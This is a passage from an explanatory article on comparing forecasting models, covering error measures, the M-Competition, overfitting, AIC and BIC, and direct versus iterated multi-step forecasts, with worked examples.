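# Ranking Forecasting Models: In-Sample Fit, Hold-Out Accuracy and Averaging Across Horizons

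## Fit, hold-out accuracy and forecast horizons

A forecasting model is a rule that turns past values of a quantity, such as monthly sales or the unemployment rate, into predictions of its later values. Forecasters usually have many models to choose from. Some are very simple, such as predicting that next month will equal this month, while others need an expert's time or a lot of computing. To choose among them, forecasters score each model's errors and rank the models by score.

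Forecasters can measure a model's errors on two sets of data. In-sample fit is how small the errors are on the data used to set the model's parameters. Hold-out accuracy is how well the model predicts later data that the forecaster withheld from it. Models often rank differently on the two measures. The hold-out ranking can also change with how far ahead the forecasts reach and how the forecaster averages the errors.

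### Fitted values and forecasts

Suppose a shop sold these numbers of an item from January to December:

100, 105, 103, 107, 113, 110, 115, 118, 114, 120, 118, 122

The twelve figures are the estimation sample, the observations a forecaster uses to choose and fit a model. One simple model is the drift model, in which next month's sales equal this month's plus a constant. Fitting it means finding the constant, which here is the average monthly change over the year, (122 − 100) / 11 = 2.

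For June the fitted model gives May's 113 plus 2, or 115. The shop sold 110. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, define a forecast error as the observation minus the forecast, so the error here is −5. The 115 is a fitted value. Although it starts from May's sales, nobody could have calculated it at the end of May, because the constant of 2 also depends on December's sales. The average change from January to May was 3.25, so a real forecast for June would have been 116.25.

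Real forecasts start at the end of December. This is the forecast origin, the date of the last observation a forecast may use. The horizon is the number of periods from the origin to the month being forecast. (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, instead use "horizon" for the whole period being forecast.) The drift model's one-step forecast, for January, is 122 + 2 = 124. Its twelve-step forecast, for the following December, is 122 + 12 × 2 = 146. The naive forecast, a useful comparison, repeats the last observation and so gives 122 for every month. The hold-out sample is the next year's sales, which were not used in the fitting.

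| Horizon | Sales | Drift forecast | Drift error | Naive error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 124 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 127 | 126 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 124 | 128 | −4 | 2 |
| 4 | 128 | 130 | −2 | 6 |
| 5 | 131 | 132 | −1 | 9 |
| 6 | 127 | 134 | −7 | 5 |
| 7 | 130 | 136 | −6 | 8 |
| 8 | 133 | 138 | −5 | 11 |
| 9 | 128 | 140 | −12 | 6 |
| 10 | 131 | 142 | −11 | 9 |
| 11 | 127 | 144 | −17 | 5 |
| 12 | 128 | 146 | −18 | 6 |

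The drift model missed January by 1 and December by 18. Sales rose by only 6 over the year, or 0.5 a month, so the constant was 1.5 too high, and a twelve-step forecast multiplies that excess by twelve. Fitted values show this kind of error poorly because each one starts from the previous month's actual sales.

Charts can mislead for a related reason. Hewamalage and colleagues warn about plots in which a forecaster remakes the naive forecast after every new observation. The forecast line then follows the data one step late and looks very accurate, because readers notice the small horizontal gap between the two lines, although the forecast error is the vertical gap.

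If the shop uses the second year to decide between the drift model and the naive forecast, that year no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of whichever it picks. Forecasters therefore often split the hold-out into validation data, which they use to select a model, and test data, which they use only to score the selected model.

### Error measures

An error measure is a formula that turns a list of errors into one score. The drift model's first four hold-out errors (1, 1, −4 and −2) illustrate the common measures. In the formulas, e is an error, y is the corresponding observation, and k is the number of errors.

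The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs and averages the sizes:

MAE = (|e₁| + … + |eₖ|) / k = (1 + 1 + 4 + 2) / 4 = 2

So the model missed by two units a month on average. The mean squared error (MSE) squares each error first:

MSE = (e₁² + … + eₖ²) / k = (1 + 1 + 16 + 4) / 4 = 5.5

A single miss of 4 now accounts for 16 of the total of 22. This weighting suits people for whom one large miss does more harm than several small ones. Everette Gardner, a US Navy supply officer, made a similar argument in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* (Armstrong and Lusk, 1983), a set of expert comments. He pointed out that inventory managers base their safety stocks on the variability of forecast errors.

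The MSE becomes a problem when it is averaged over several series, because it depends on their scale. If one series has values a hundred times as large as another's, the same percentage error gives a squared error ten thousand times as large. Michael Geurts, another of the commentators, gave the example of gross national product (GNP) and the unemployment rate, where the average of the two MSEs favours whichever model forecasts GNP best.

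The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) removes the units by dividing each error by the observation:

MAPE = 100 × (|e₁ / y₁| + … + |eₖ / yₖ|) / k = 100 × (1/125 + 1/127 + 4/124 + 2/128) / 4 ≈ 1.6%

When Hyndman and Koehler wrote, most textbooks recommended the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is infinite or undefined if any observation is zero. Two of their examples, monthly returns on Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, contain exact zeros, and they stressed that such data are not unusual. A milder problem is that a few very large percentage errors can pull the mean up, so Gardner preferred the median to describe a typical error.

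Hyndman and Koehler proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) instead. It divides the MAE by the average size of the naive forecast's one-step errors on the estimation sample, which is just the average size of the change from one period to the next. The shop's eleven monthly changes in the first year have an average size of 4:

MASE = MAE / (mean absolute one-period change in the estimation sample) = 2 / 4 = 0.5

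The score has no units, and it can be calculated unless every observation in the estimation sample is the same. But it is easy to misread at long horizons, because its denominator is always a one-step error. Over all twelve months, the naive forecast has an MAE of 6.25 and a MASE of about 1.56. A model with a MASE of 1.3 over the same months has therefore beaten the naive forecast, even though its score is above 1.

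### The array of errors

A real comparison involves several models and many series, often with more than one origin, and each error then needs four labels:

e(m, s, t, h) = y(s, t + h) − f(m, s, t, h)

Here f is the forecast from model m for series s, made at origin t for h periods ahead, and y is the actual value. The errors form a four-dimensional array. The shop's table is a small slice of such an array, with two models, one series, one origin and twelve horizons.

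Forecasters store their results this way. Akram and Hyndman prepared a data file for the M3-Competition, a large forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000. Alongside this file, their software package holds the contestants' forecasts in one table per method, with a row for each series and 18 columns for the forecasts. Subtracting these forecasts from the observations gives the error array, which has no dimension for the forecast origin because each series had only one origin.

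Hyndman and Koehler distinguish two ways of collecting out-of-sample errors. A forecaster can fix the origin and vary the horizon, as in the shop's table, or fix the horizon and move the origin forward, which is called a rolling origin. A fixed origin gives the shop a single twelve-step error, so one bad December could determine the result. A rolling origin can give many twelve-step errors, but only if the hold-out is long enough.

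To publish a ranking, someone has to reduce this array to one number per model, and each step involves a choice. In the shop's table, the MAE over horizons 1 to 6 is 2.67 for the drift model and 5.0 for the naive forecast, so the drift model ranks first. Over horizons 1 to 12, the MAEs are 7.08 and 6.25, so the naive forecast ranks first. Both rankings use the same forecasts and differ only in the horizons they average over. The drift model also has the better in-sample fit, with a mean absolute one-step error of 3.45 against 4. A shop that reorders every month has good reason to prefer the first ranking, and a shop signing a year's supply contract the second, but neither can use the error measure to choose between them.

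### The M-Competition and its tables

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982), usually known as the M-Competition, set the pattern for later forecasting contests. Its organisers collected 1001 series from firms, industries and countries, of which 181 were yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly. They filled quotas for different kinds of data, so the collection is broad but not a random sample. All the methods extrapolated each series from its own past, without using information about causes.

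Experts ran the methods they knew best, whereas one person had run every method in an earlier study by two of the same authors. The paper lists 24 methods. MOFC's *M1 competition*, a summary page from the research centre that continues the contests, describes these as 15 methods and nine variations of them. Some entries differ only in whether the forecaster first removed the seasonal pattern from the data.

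Three methods ran on only 111 of the series, every ninth one starting from the fourth. One was the Box-Jenkins procedure, in which an analyst studies each series and picks a model by hand. It took more than an hour per series. The paper's main tables therefore appear twice, once for 21 methods on all the series and once for all 24 methods on the 111 series.

For each series, the organisers set aside the last 6 observations if the data were yearly, 8 if quarterly and 18 if monthly, and fitted the methods to the rest. Where a method had parameters to estimate, the forecasters generally chose the values that minimised the one-step mean squared error. To forecast more than one step ahead, they used earlier forecasts in place of observations that were not yet available. Makridakis and colleagues state that the held-out values were never used to choose a model or estimate its parameters.

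A method that ran on every series has 617 × 18 + 203 × 8 + 181 × 6 = 13,816 hold-out errors, and 11,106 of them, about four in five, come from monthly data. The full breakdown by type of series ran to many thousands of pages, so the authors printed summaries and offered the rest on computer tape. The series and a set of the forecasts can still be downloaded from the International Institute of Forecasters' *M-Competition* page, so readers can calculate other summaries.

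Those summaries use five measures: the MAPE, the MSE, the median absolute percentage error, the average rank, and the percentage of cases in which one method beat another. In the MAPE tables each row is a method, and the columns run from left to right as follows:

- "model fitting", the average one-step error on the estimation sample
- single horizons: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 18
- averages over horizon bands, that is, ranges of horizons: 1–4, 1–6, 1–8, 1–12, 1–15 and 1–18
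- n(max), the number of series behind the row, which differs a little between methods because the authors dropped a few series with errors above 1000%

The tables of percentages do without the bands and end in one average of all forecasts.

Several experts who commented on the paper complained about its presentation, and Armstrong and Lusk report that some found the table headings confusing. Lola Lopes, a psychologist, wondered whether it would take another computer program to explain the 34 tables. The tables are easier to use if you start with a question and look for the column that fits it.

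The model-fitting column shows how closely each method followed the data it was tuned on. It includes no hold-out forecasts, and a method's result there was a weak guide to its results in the columns to the right. The authors warn that the Bayesian procedure's entries in this column have no meaning, because the procedure started from preset assumptions and had no fitting stage.

The column for horizon 1 suits a stock manager who orders one month ahead, and horizon 12 suits a planner who needs a figure for the same month next year. The bands are for people who must use one method for every period up to some limit and who mind errors equally across that range. The choice of column matters because the best method changed with the horizon, and the 1–18 average does not show at which horizons a method did well.

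The hold-out lengths also affect which series each column includes. All 1001 series contribute to horizons 1 to 6, apart from the few that the authors dropped. Yearly series stop at horizon 6 and quarterly series at 8, so the columns for horizons 12, 15 and 18 include only the 617 monthly series. If a method's average error changes between horizons 6 and 12, the change may come partly from the longer horizon and partly from the loss of the yearly and quarterly series. Separating the two effects requires following the same series across all the horizons, using the array or the paper's tables for monthly data.

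## Why a closer fit can come with worse forecasts

In the shop's data, the drift model fitted the first year more closely than the naive forecast did, but its forecasts for the next twelve months were worse on average. Four things can cause this. Estimating a model's parameters fits it partly to noise, and searching through many models adds to the problem. Forecasters usually measure fit one step ahead, even when they need forecasts for a whole year. And the process behind the data can change after the estimation sample ends. These causes often act together, but they need different remedies. The usual penalties for complicated models, AIC and BIC, address the fitting to noise that comes from estimation, but only some of what comes from searching.

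### Estimation uses up noise

Take a very simple model, in which monthly sales vary around a constant level μ. The noise has variance σ² and is independent from month to month. A forecaster who does not know μ estimates it by ȳ, the mean of n observed months. No other constant gives a smaller sum of squared errors on those months, not even μ itself. The exact difference is

Σ(y − ȳ)² = Σ(y − μ)² − n(ȳ − μ)²

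Now suppose the forecaster uses ȳ to predict n new months, y′. Their noise is unrelated to ȳ, so averaging over the possible new months gives

Σ(y′ − ȳ)² = Σ(y′ − μ)² + n(ȳ − μ)²

The term n(ȳ − μ)² appears in both lines with opposite signs. It measures how far noise pulled the estimate from the true level. It makes the fit look better and the forecasts worse by the same amount, σ² on average.

The same is true of a linear regression, except that the amount is kσ², where k is now the number of parameters. The regression is y = Xβ + ε, where y holds the n observations, X has a row for each observation and a column for each explanatory variable, β holds the k true coefficients, and ε is the noise. Least squares gives the fitted values Hy, where H = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ.

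1. H leaves Xβ unchanged, so the fitted values are Xβ + Hε, the true pattern plus some of the noise.
2. H is a projection, so the expected squared length of Hε is σ² times the sum of H's diagonal. That sum equals k, which gives kσ².
3. The in-sample errors are ε − Hε. Their squared length is that of ε minus that of Hε, or nσ² − kσ² on average.
4. Suppose new observations arrive at the same design points, meaning the same rows of X with fresh noise ε′. The errors are now ε′ − Hε. The two parts are independent, so their expected squared lengths add up to nσ² + kσ².

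Dividing by n turns these totals into mean squared errors:

expected in-sample error = σ²(1 − k/n)

expected error on new data = σ²(1 + k/n)

Statisticians call the gap between expected in-sample and out-of-sample error, 2kσ²/n, the optimism of the fit. The University of Michigan's *Mallow's Cp derivation* works through it line by line. A lecture slide by Abu-Mostafa plots both errors against the number of observations, with in-sample error rising towards σ² and out-of-sample error falling towards it.

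Suppose we fit two models to 40 observations with a noise variance of 100. One model has 2 parameters, and the other has the same 2 plus 8 more for variables that have no effect.

| Parameters | Expected in-sample error | Expected error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 105 |
| 10 | 75 | 125 |

The larger model's in-sample error is 20 lower than the smaller model's, but its error on new data is 20 higher. Each useless parameter lowers the in-sample error by 2.5 and raises the error on new data by the same amount. With 400 observations, the larger model would still fit better and forecast worse, but the differences would be only 2.

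Extra parameters improve forecasts if they capture enough to outweigh the noise in their estimates. If leaving out the eight variables added more than 20 to the smaller model's mean squared error, the larger model would predict better. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) warn that complex models tend to do worse out of sample, subject to a similar condition.

The calculation is generous to both models, because real forecasts rarely come with the same explanatory values as the past. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, worked out what happens when the new values are fresh draws. For least squares, the expected error is never smaller than at the old design points. If the explanatory variables follow a normal distribution and the linear model is correct, the additional error is

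(σ²k/n) × (k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

This raises the small model's expected error from 105 to 105.4 and the large model's from 125 to 134.5. These figures are approximate for time series, because the formula assumes independent rows but the explanatory variables are often past values of the series itself.

### What AIC and BIC add to the fit

A forecaster who knows the noise variance can correct the fit by adding the optimism back, as Mallows' Cp does. In the example, this gives 95 + 10 = 105 and 75 + 50 = 125, which ranks the models correctly.

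Akaike's information criterion (AIC) extends the idea to any model that a forecaster fits by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto derive it as an estimate of the expected loss on a new random sample from the same source. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) has a heavier penalty. For a regression with normal noise, and leaving out constants that all models share, the formulas are

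AIC = n ln(in-sample MSE) + 2k

BIC = n ln(in-sample MSE) + k ln(n)

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. The in-sample error is 95 for the smaller model and 75 for the larger one, and this closer fit lowers both criteria by 40 × ln(95/75), or about 9.5 points. The larger model's eight extra parameters add 16 points to its AIC and 29.5 to its BIC, so both criteria favour the smaller model.

The AIC and BIC penalties suit different assumptions about the true model. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2004), in *A Comparison of Direct and Iterated Multistep AR Methods*, summarise the theory for autoregressions, which predict a series from its own past values, or lags. If the true number of lags is finite and among those the forecaster considers, BIC will select it given enough data. If the true number is infinite, every candidate is an approximation, and theory favours AIC when the forecaster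 fits a separate model for each horizon.

### Searching finds the luckiest model

AIC's penalty of 2k is right on average for a model chosen in advance, but forecasters more often fit many models and keep the best. Hansen (2010) studies the consequences in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, a preliminary paper that includes a proof of its main theorem. He compares the estimated parameters with the true ones on both the estimation sample and new data. The estimated parameters always score at least as well as the true ones on the estimation sample, and the difference is the overfit. They usually score worse on new data.

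If the score is twice the log-likelihood, then for a correctly specified model and two large samples of equal size, the overfit averages k and the difference on new data averages −k. This is the optimism formula in other units. In the regression example, an overfit of 10 lowers the in-sample mean squared error by 10 × 100 / 40 = 25, as before.

Hansen adds that a model's expected loss on new data depends on how much it overfits the particular sample. If a ten-parameter model overfits by 15, its expected loss on new data is 15, not 10. The constant-level model shows why, since the same n(ȳ − μ)² appeared there with opposite signs. The actual loss varies around this expectation with a variance of four times the overfit, so a model that overfits badly can still do well on new data by chance. On average, though, the gain from overfitting disappears on new data and the score falls by the same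 amount again.

This matters when a forecaster compares models. Hansen splits a model's in-sample score into three parts:

- its genuine quality, which is how well it would do with the best parameter values
- ordinary noise, which would affect the score even if the forecaster knew those values
- the overfit, which he calls "deceptive noise" because it raises the score while lowering the expected quality of the forecasts

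If many models are about equally good, the one with the best score has probably overfitted the most. Hansen calls this a winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

In Hansen's clearest example, several regressions each use one explanatory variable, and none of the variables is related to the outcome. The forecaster picks the model with the best AIC. Hansen reverses the sign of AIC and scales it to match the out-of-sample score, so higher is better in both columns. A forecast that ignored all the variables would score about −100.

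| Models compared | Expected best AIC | Expected score of that model on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101.00 | −101.01 |
| 5 | −99.24 | −102.81 |
| 10 | −98.24 | −103.84 |
| 20 | −97.15 | −104.94 |

For a single model, AIC is almost exactly right. With twenty to choose from, it is too optimistic by 7.79, and the forecaster has picked the model with the worst expected forecasts, so choosing at random would have been better. BIC would not help, because every model has one parameter, so the penalty is the same for all of them and cannot change their order.

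The example is extreme because none of the models has any merit. If one were far better than the rest, its true quality would dominate the comparison. *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, by Inoue and Kilian, shows that information criteria can, under suitable conditions, find the best approximating model as the sample grows. This is compatible with Hansen's result, which applies when a sample of ordinary size is used to choose among many models of similar quality.

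The search can also take place inside one modelling procedure. In best subset selection, a program tries combinations of explanatory variables and keeps the one with the best balance of fit and size. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) measures how much fitting this involves using degrees of freedom, which is the sum of the covariances between each observation and its fitted value, divided by the noise variance σ². For an ordinary regression, it equals the number of parameters.

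Tibshirani simulated 100 data sets, each with 20 observations and 10 candidate variables. When the search kept slightly fewer than 3 variables on average, it used about 9 degrees of freedom, roughly six more than the number of variables kept. The optimism is 2σ²/n times the degrees of freedom, so a penalty that counts only 3 parameters adds 0.3σ² when the correct amount is about 0.9σ².

The lasso also selects variables, but it shrinks the coefficients towards zero, which on average exactly offsets the extra overfitting from the search. Hansen likewise recommends shrinkage, or averaging several models, when there are many close candidates.

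Two of his applications show the problem in real data. In one, he modelled five US interest rates with 1 to 12 monthly lags. He estimated the parameters on odd-numbered months and tested them on even-numbered months, then did the reverse. Both times, two lags gave the best out-of-sample fit, but AIC selected ten. BIC selected two lags in one half and one in the other. In the richest version of the model, going from 2 to 12 lags raised the log-likelihood of the odd months from 2,953 to 3,253 when the parameters were estimated on those same months. The log-likelihood of the odd months fell from 2,874 to 2,699 when the parameters were estimated on the even months. The two halves cover the same decades, so a change in the economy after the estimation sample cannot explain the difference.

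The other application forecast 131 US macroeconomic series a year ahead. Hansen started from a simple regression and added whichever of 260 further variables most improved its fit on data from 1960 to 1994. He reported nine of the series in detail. The fit improved for all nine, but the error on later data rose for seven. For the unemployment rate, the in-sample mean squared error fell from 1.02 to 0.55, while the out-of-sample error rose from 0.26 to 0.56. This evidence is harder to interpret because the simple regression's own error fell from 1.02 to 0.26 between the two periods. Conditions had clearly changed, which may explain some of the larger model's failure.

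### A one-step fit and a twelve-step forecast

Hansen fitted those regressions directly to outcomes a year ahead. More often, forecasters fit a model to predict one period ahead and then use it for longer horizons. Makridakis (1995), in *Forecasting accuracy and system complexity*, wrote that this practice assumes that the model with the best fit will forecast best, and that the best model one step ahead will also be best at two, three or more steps. He argued that neither assumption holds for many economic and business series.

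There are two main ways to forecast several steps ahead. An iterated forecast applies a one-step model repeatedly to its own predictions, as in the M-Competition. A direct forecast uses a separate model for each horizon, such as a regression of sales on sales twelve months earlier.

Suppose demand for an item moves slowly around its average, with 95% of any departure remaining a month later. Recorded sales equal demand plus one-off disturbances, such as bad weather, which account for 20% of the variance of sales. The correlation between sales in successive months is then 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the correlation between sales twelve months apart is 0.8 × 0.95¹², or about 0.43.

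A forecaster who does not know this fits an autoregression with one lag, which predicts next month's departure from the average as a fixed multiple of this month's. With plenty of data, the estimated multiple is 0.76, a compromise between the disturbances, which vanish within a month, and the demand, which mostly persists. This is the best multiple for a one-month forecast, and it gives a mean squared error of 42% of the variance of sales.

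Iterating the model twelve times applies the compromise twelve times, so the multiple shrinks to 0.76¹², or about 0.04, and the forecast is practically the average. A direct twelve-month regression gives the correct multiple of 0.43. The direct forecast's mean squared error is 81% of the variance of sales, against 97% for the iterated forecast. The two approaches are the same model at one month, so the one-step fit does not reveal the problem.

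The problem here is misspecification, meaning that no choice of parameters makes the model match the real process. Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of error in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, for linear systems whose state the forecaster only partly observes. With unlimited data, direct forecasts are never more biased than iterated ones and can be much less biased. But if the forecaster observes the full state and the model is correct, iterated forecasts have the smaller estimation error, because a direct approach must estimate more parameters as the horizon grows.

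Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, dispute the common view that iterated forecasts are always more biased than direct ones. They show that a linear model with two lags can reproduce any direct two-step forecast with the right one-step coefficients. In the sales example, iterating a multiple of about 0.93 would produce the direct twelve-month forecast. But one-step fitting would never select 0.93, because it predicts the next month less well than 0.76 does. The two papers are compatible because Green and colleagues compare the best coefficients each approach could have, while Somalwar and colleagues compare the coefficients that fitting produces.

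For nonlinear models, the bias can be in either direction. Green and colleagues trained small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead on a standard data set. The iterated networks had lower average error than the direct ones, but their errors varied more between training runs.

Economists had tended to favour direct forecasts because simple autoregressions are unlikely to be correct. Marcellino and colleagues compared direct and iterated forecasts on 171 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, at horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, re-estimating every model at each forecast origin. Iterated forecasts usually had a modestly lower mean squared error, particularly in models with lags chosen by AIC, and their advantage grew with the horizon.

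The exceptions are consistent with the theory. For wages, prices and money, direct forecasts beat iterated forecasts from models with few lags, but not those from models with many. These series probably depend on a longer past than a short autoregression can include, so adding lags removed much of the misspecification. One-step fitting is therefore a risk to check for, but replacing every iterated forecast with a direct one would often make the forecasts less accurate.

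Using a finer time unit can also improve a model's fit while making its forecasts worse. Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, forecast a year of Portuguese public contracts for IT services from annual, quarterly, monthly, biweekly, weekly and daily data. Forecasting a year takes one step with annual data and 365 with daily data. The naive forecast explained 30% of the in-sample variation in the annual data and 78% in the daily data, but its error in the yearly total rose from 18% to 24%.

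Moreira attributes such results to errors that compound when a model uses its own predictions as inputs. That is plausible for the more elaborate models, one of which missed the yearly total by 426% with daily data. It cannot explain the naive forecast, which has no estimated coefficients whose errors could compound. A simpler explanation is that the daily fit measures accuracy one day ahead, which has little to do with predicting a year. The study uses only one data set, so it can only illustrate the point.

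AIC and BIC, as usually calculated, do not correct for any of this. Marcellino and colleagues followed convention and computed both criteria from one-step errors for the iterated forecasts, using errors at the relevant horizon only for the direct forecasts. In the sales example, AIC would estimate quite accurately how well the autoregression predicts next month's sales but give no information about how well it predicts next year's. Dumitrescu and Hansen (2013), in *Parameter Estimation with Out-of-Sample Objective*, make the general point that a model can perform much worse when forecasters estimate it by one criterion and judge it by another.

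### The process changes after the sample ends

Estimation, searching and one-step fitting can each reverse a ranking even when the process behind the data never changes. In economic and business series, that process may change too. Makridakis plots real copper prices over four periods, each longer than the one before. Prices appear to fall in the first, stay constant in the second, rise in the third and fall again in the fourth, which starts in 1800. The pattern that a closely fitting model extends into the future therefore depends on which period it was fitted to.

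Makridakis cites prediction intervals as evidence that patterns do not stay constant. A 95% interval should miss the outcome 5% of the time, but in an earlier study of his, 17% of outcomes fell outside the interval at one step ahead and 26% at six steps. Changing patterns could explain this, but intervals are also too narrow when forecasters ignore the uncertainty in their parameter estimates or the search that led to the model. The figures show that fitted models make forecasters overconfident, but not how much of that overconfidence is due to changing patterns.

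The shop has the same difficulty on a small scale. Its average monthly growth was 1.5 lower in the second year, so growth may have slowed. But the monthly changes vary so much that, if they are independent, this difference has a standard error of about 1.5. Growth could have been constant and the first-year estimate too high. Hansen warns that selecting a model can create a large gap between fit and forecasts even when all the parameters are constant, so such a gap does not by itself show that the process behind the data has changed.

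When change does occur, it can reverse a ranking, because models depend to different degrees on whatever changed. In the earlier example of regressions with 2 and 10 parameters, if the eight extra variables do matter and are uncorrelated with the other two, leaving them out adds 80 to the smaller model's mean squared error. The in-sample errors are then 175 for the smaller model and 75 for the larger. The closer fit lowers both AIC and BIC by 40 × ln(175/75), or about 34 points, which is more than either criterion's penalty for the extra parameters. Both criteria therefore favour the larger model. This is the right choice for new data from the same process, because the larger model's expected error is 125, against 185 for the smaller.

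Then the eight variables lose their influence. The larger model still applies the old coefficients, and its expected error rises to 100 + 25 + 80 = 205. The smaller model never used those variables, so its expected error falls to 105.

This may partly explain why simple methods often hold up well. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos write in *Forecasting in social settings* (2020) that changes in the process tend to affect such methods less. The form of a model matters as well as its size. Hansen cites work by the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry, who argue that a model of a series' changes is less sensitive to a shift in its average than a model of its level. If sales drop permanently from 100 to 80, a model with a fixed average of 100 keeps forecasting too high until someone re-estimates it. A model of monthly changes starts from the latest observation, so it recovers as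 soon as the forecast origin passes the drop. The forecasts it made before the drop are just as wrong as the other model's.

AIC and BIC cannot account for such a shift, because both rely on the assumption that new data will come from the same process as the old. A heavier penalty would sometimes have led the forecaster to choose the model that still forecast well after the change, but only by accident. In the regression example, it would have meant rejecting eight variables that were improving the forecasts at the time.

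## How well fit has predicted later accuracy

Theory explains why a closer fit can come with worse forecasts, but not how often this happens. To find out, some researchers run many methods and correlate their in-sample errors with their hold-out errors. Others choose a method by its fit, choose again by a different rule, and compare the resulting forecasts. The correlations are easier to calculate, but comparing rules is more useful to a forecaster because it shows how much a poor choice reduces accuracy.

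### Correlations between fit and accuracy

*Sampling distributions of post-sample forecasting errors* (Makridakis and Winkler, 1989) compared fitting errors with errors on later data and found large discrepancies. Makridakis later summarised the correlations between fit and hold-out accuracy from this paper and from one he had published in 1986. They were about 0.2 at horizons 1 to 3, fell towards 0.1 by horizon 5 and reached zero by horizon 12. Even at the shortest horizons, fit therefore explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy (the square of 0.2).

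To calculate such a correlation for one series, a researcher pairs each method's in-sample error with its hold-out error at a given horizon. A correlation of 1 means that the method with the closest fit also forecasts best, while a correlation of zero means that fit gives little help in choosing a method. A researcher could instead correlate one method's errors across many series, but that would only show whether the method forecasts more accurately on the series it fits more closely. Makridakis uses his figures to argue against choosing models by fit, so he presumably means correlations across methods.

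The correlation can be low even when fit is a precise measure of quality. Suppose each method has a true quality q, and both its in-sample error and its hold-out error equal q plus unrelated noise. Then

correlation = var(q) / √[(var(q) + var(in-sample noise)) × (var(q) + var(hold-out noise))]

If the standard deviations are 10 for q, 5 for the in-sample noise and 20 for the hold-out noise, the correlation is 0.40. If the forecaster then drops the obviously unsuitable methods, and the standard deviation of q among the rest is 3, the correlation falls to 0.08, although the in-sample errors are as precise as before. Doubling the hold-out noise in the original example also reduces the correlation, from 0.40 to 0.22. Some of the decline that Makridakis reports may therefore come from the greater noise at long horizons.

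Overfitting can even make the correlation between in-sample fit and later accuracy negative, especially when the candidate models are about equally good. When they are, choosing the wrong one reduces accuracy only slightly, but the correlation alone doesn't measure the size of that loss.

Pant and Starbuck (1990), in *Innocents in the Forest*, compared fit with later accuracy on the M-Competition data and found that the relationship depends on the error measure. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, gives their rank correlations for two measures, the MAPE and the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the MSE.

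| Error measure and methods | One step ahead | Six steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE, 21 methods | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| RMSE, 13 methods with seasonal adjustment | −0.15 | −0.20 |
| RMSE, the same 13 on standardised data | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| MAPE, the same 13 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Pant and Starbuck concluded that better-fitting models do not predict better if researchers use squared errors, but would if they used more reliable measures. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, read the same results more pessimistically. They write that the other two measures Pant and Starbuck tried were not much better than squared error. The data cannot settle this, because with only 13 methods a rank correlation has a standard error of about 0.29 when there is no true relationship. The correlation of 0.49 is therefore suggestive, and the other figures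 are all compatible with zero.

There is separate evidence that squared error is part of the problem. Armstrong and his colleague Fred Collopy ranked 11 methods by hold-out accuracy on subsets of 18 or 20 M-Competition series. The average correlation between rankings from different subsets was 0.50 for the MAPE but only 0.20 for the RMSE. If a method's accuracy on some series predicts its accuracy on others so poorly, we should not expect its fit to predict much better. Larger samples help, but a few series can still dominate. Armstrong cites Chris Chatfield, who reanalyzed the full competition and found that a Bayesian method had the lowest RMSE because of large errors in just five of the 1001 series.

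Armstrong also lists older studies, most of them in economics. Thomas Mayer examined 99 comparisons from journals published between 1954 and 1975 and concluded that fit was a poor guide to accuracy. In another study, models of interest rates explained up to 99.6% of the past variation but were less accurate than the naive forecast for the next month. In 1945, the economist Milton Friedman used a closely fitting regression to design two alloys for turbine blades. The regression predicted that each would last several hundred hours at high temperature, but both broke in under four hours.

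Armstrong concludes that fit is a weak measure but not a useless one. A model that explains none of the past is unlikely to forecast well, so fit can help a forecaster discard bad candidates. It helps much less in choosing among the good ones.

### Choosing by past forecasts

The obvious alternative is to choose the method that has forecast best so far. Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding Simulation*, turned this idea into a procedure that tests several methods with a rolling origin on the later part of the estimation sample. The procedure sets each method's parameters and selects a method separately for each horizon, so the forecasts for next month and next year may come from different methods.

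On the M-Competition's subsample of 111 series, this procedure beat the competition's best method by a large margin. That was a demanding benchmark, because nobody could have known in advance which method would do best. However, Makridakis published the procedure eight years after the competition, when its data and results were already familiar. The procedure also differed from ordinary practice by tuning parameters for each horizon, choosing between methods by how accurately they forecast and letting the choice vary with the horizon. The margin does not show which of these differences helped, or how the same methods would have done if Makridakis had chosen among them by fit.

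### Four rules on 998 series

Fildes and Petropoulos made that comparison on the 998 monthly series in the M3-Competition that had at least 126 observations, cutting each one to 126. Their 12 methods included the naive forecast, several kinds of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta. Exponential smoothing gives recent observations more weight than old ones. ARIMA predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. Theta, the top performer in the M3-Competition, amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus half the series' long-run trend. Some methods appeared twice among the 12, applied once to the raw data and once to data with the seasonal pattern removed.

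Every method forecast 1 to 18 months ahead from each origin between month 48 and month 108. That makes 61 origins and about 13 million forecasts. Months 49 to 90 were the first validation data. At month 90, Fildes and Petropoulos selected a method for each series and used it to forecast the following months, which were the test data. They then moved forward a month, added the new errors to the validation record and selected again. They tried four selection rules:

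- Best fit: take the method with the lowest one-step mean squared error on the data used to fit it, and use it for every horizon.
- Best one-step forecast: take the method with the lowest one-step MAPE on the validation data, and use it for every horizon.
- Best at the matching horizon: take the method with the lowest validation MAPE at horizon h, and use it only for horizon h.
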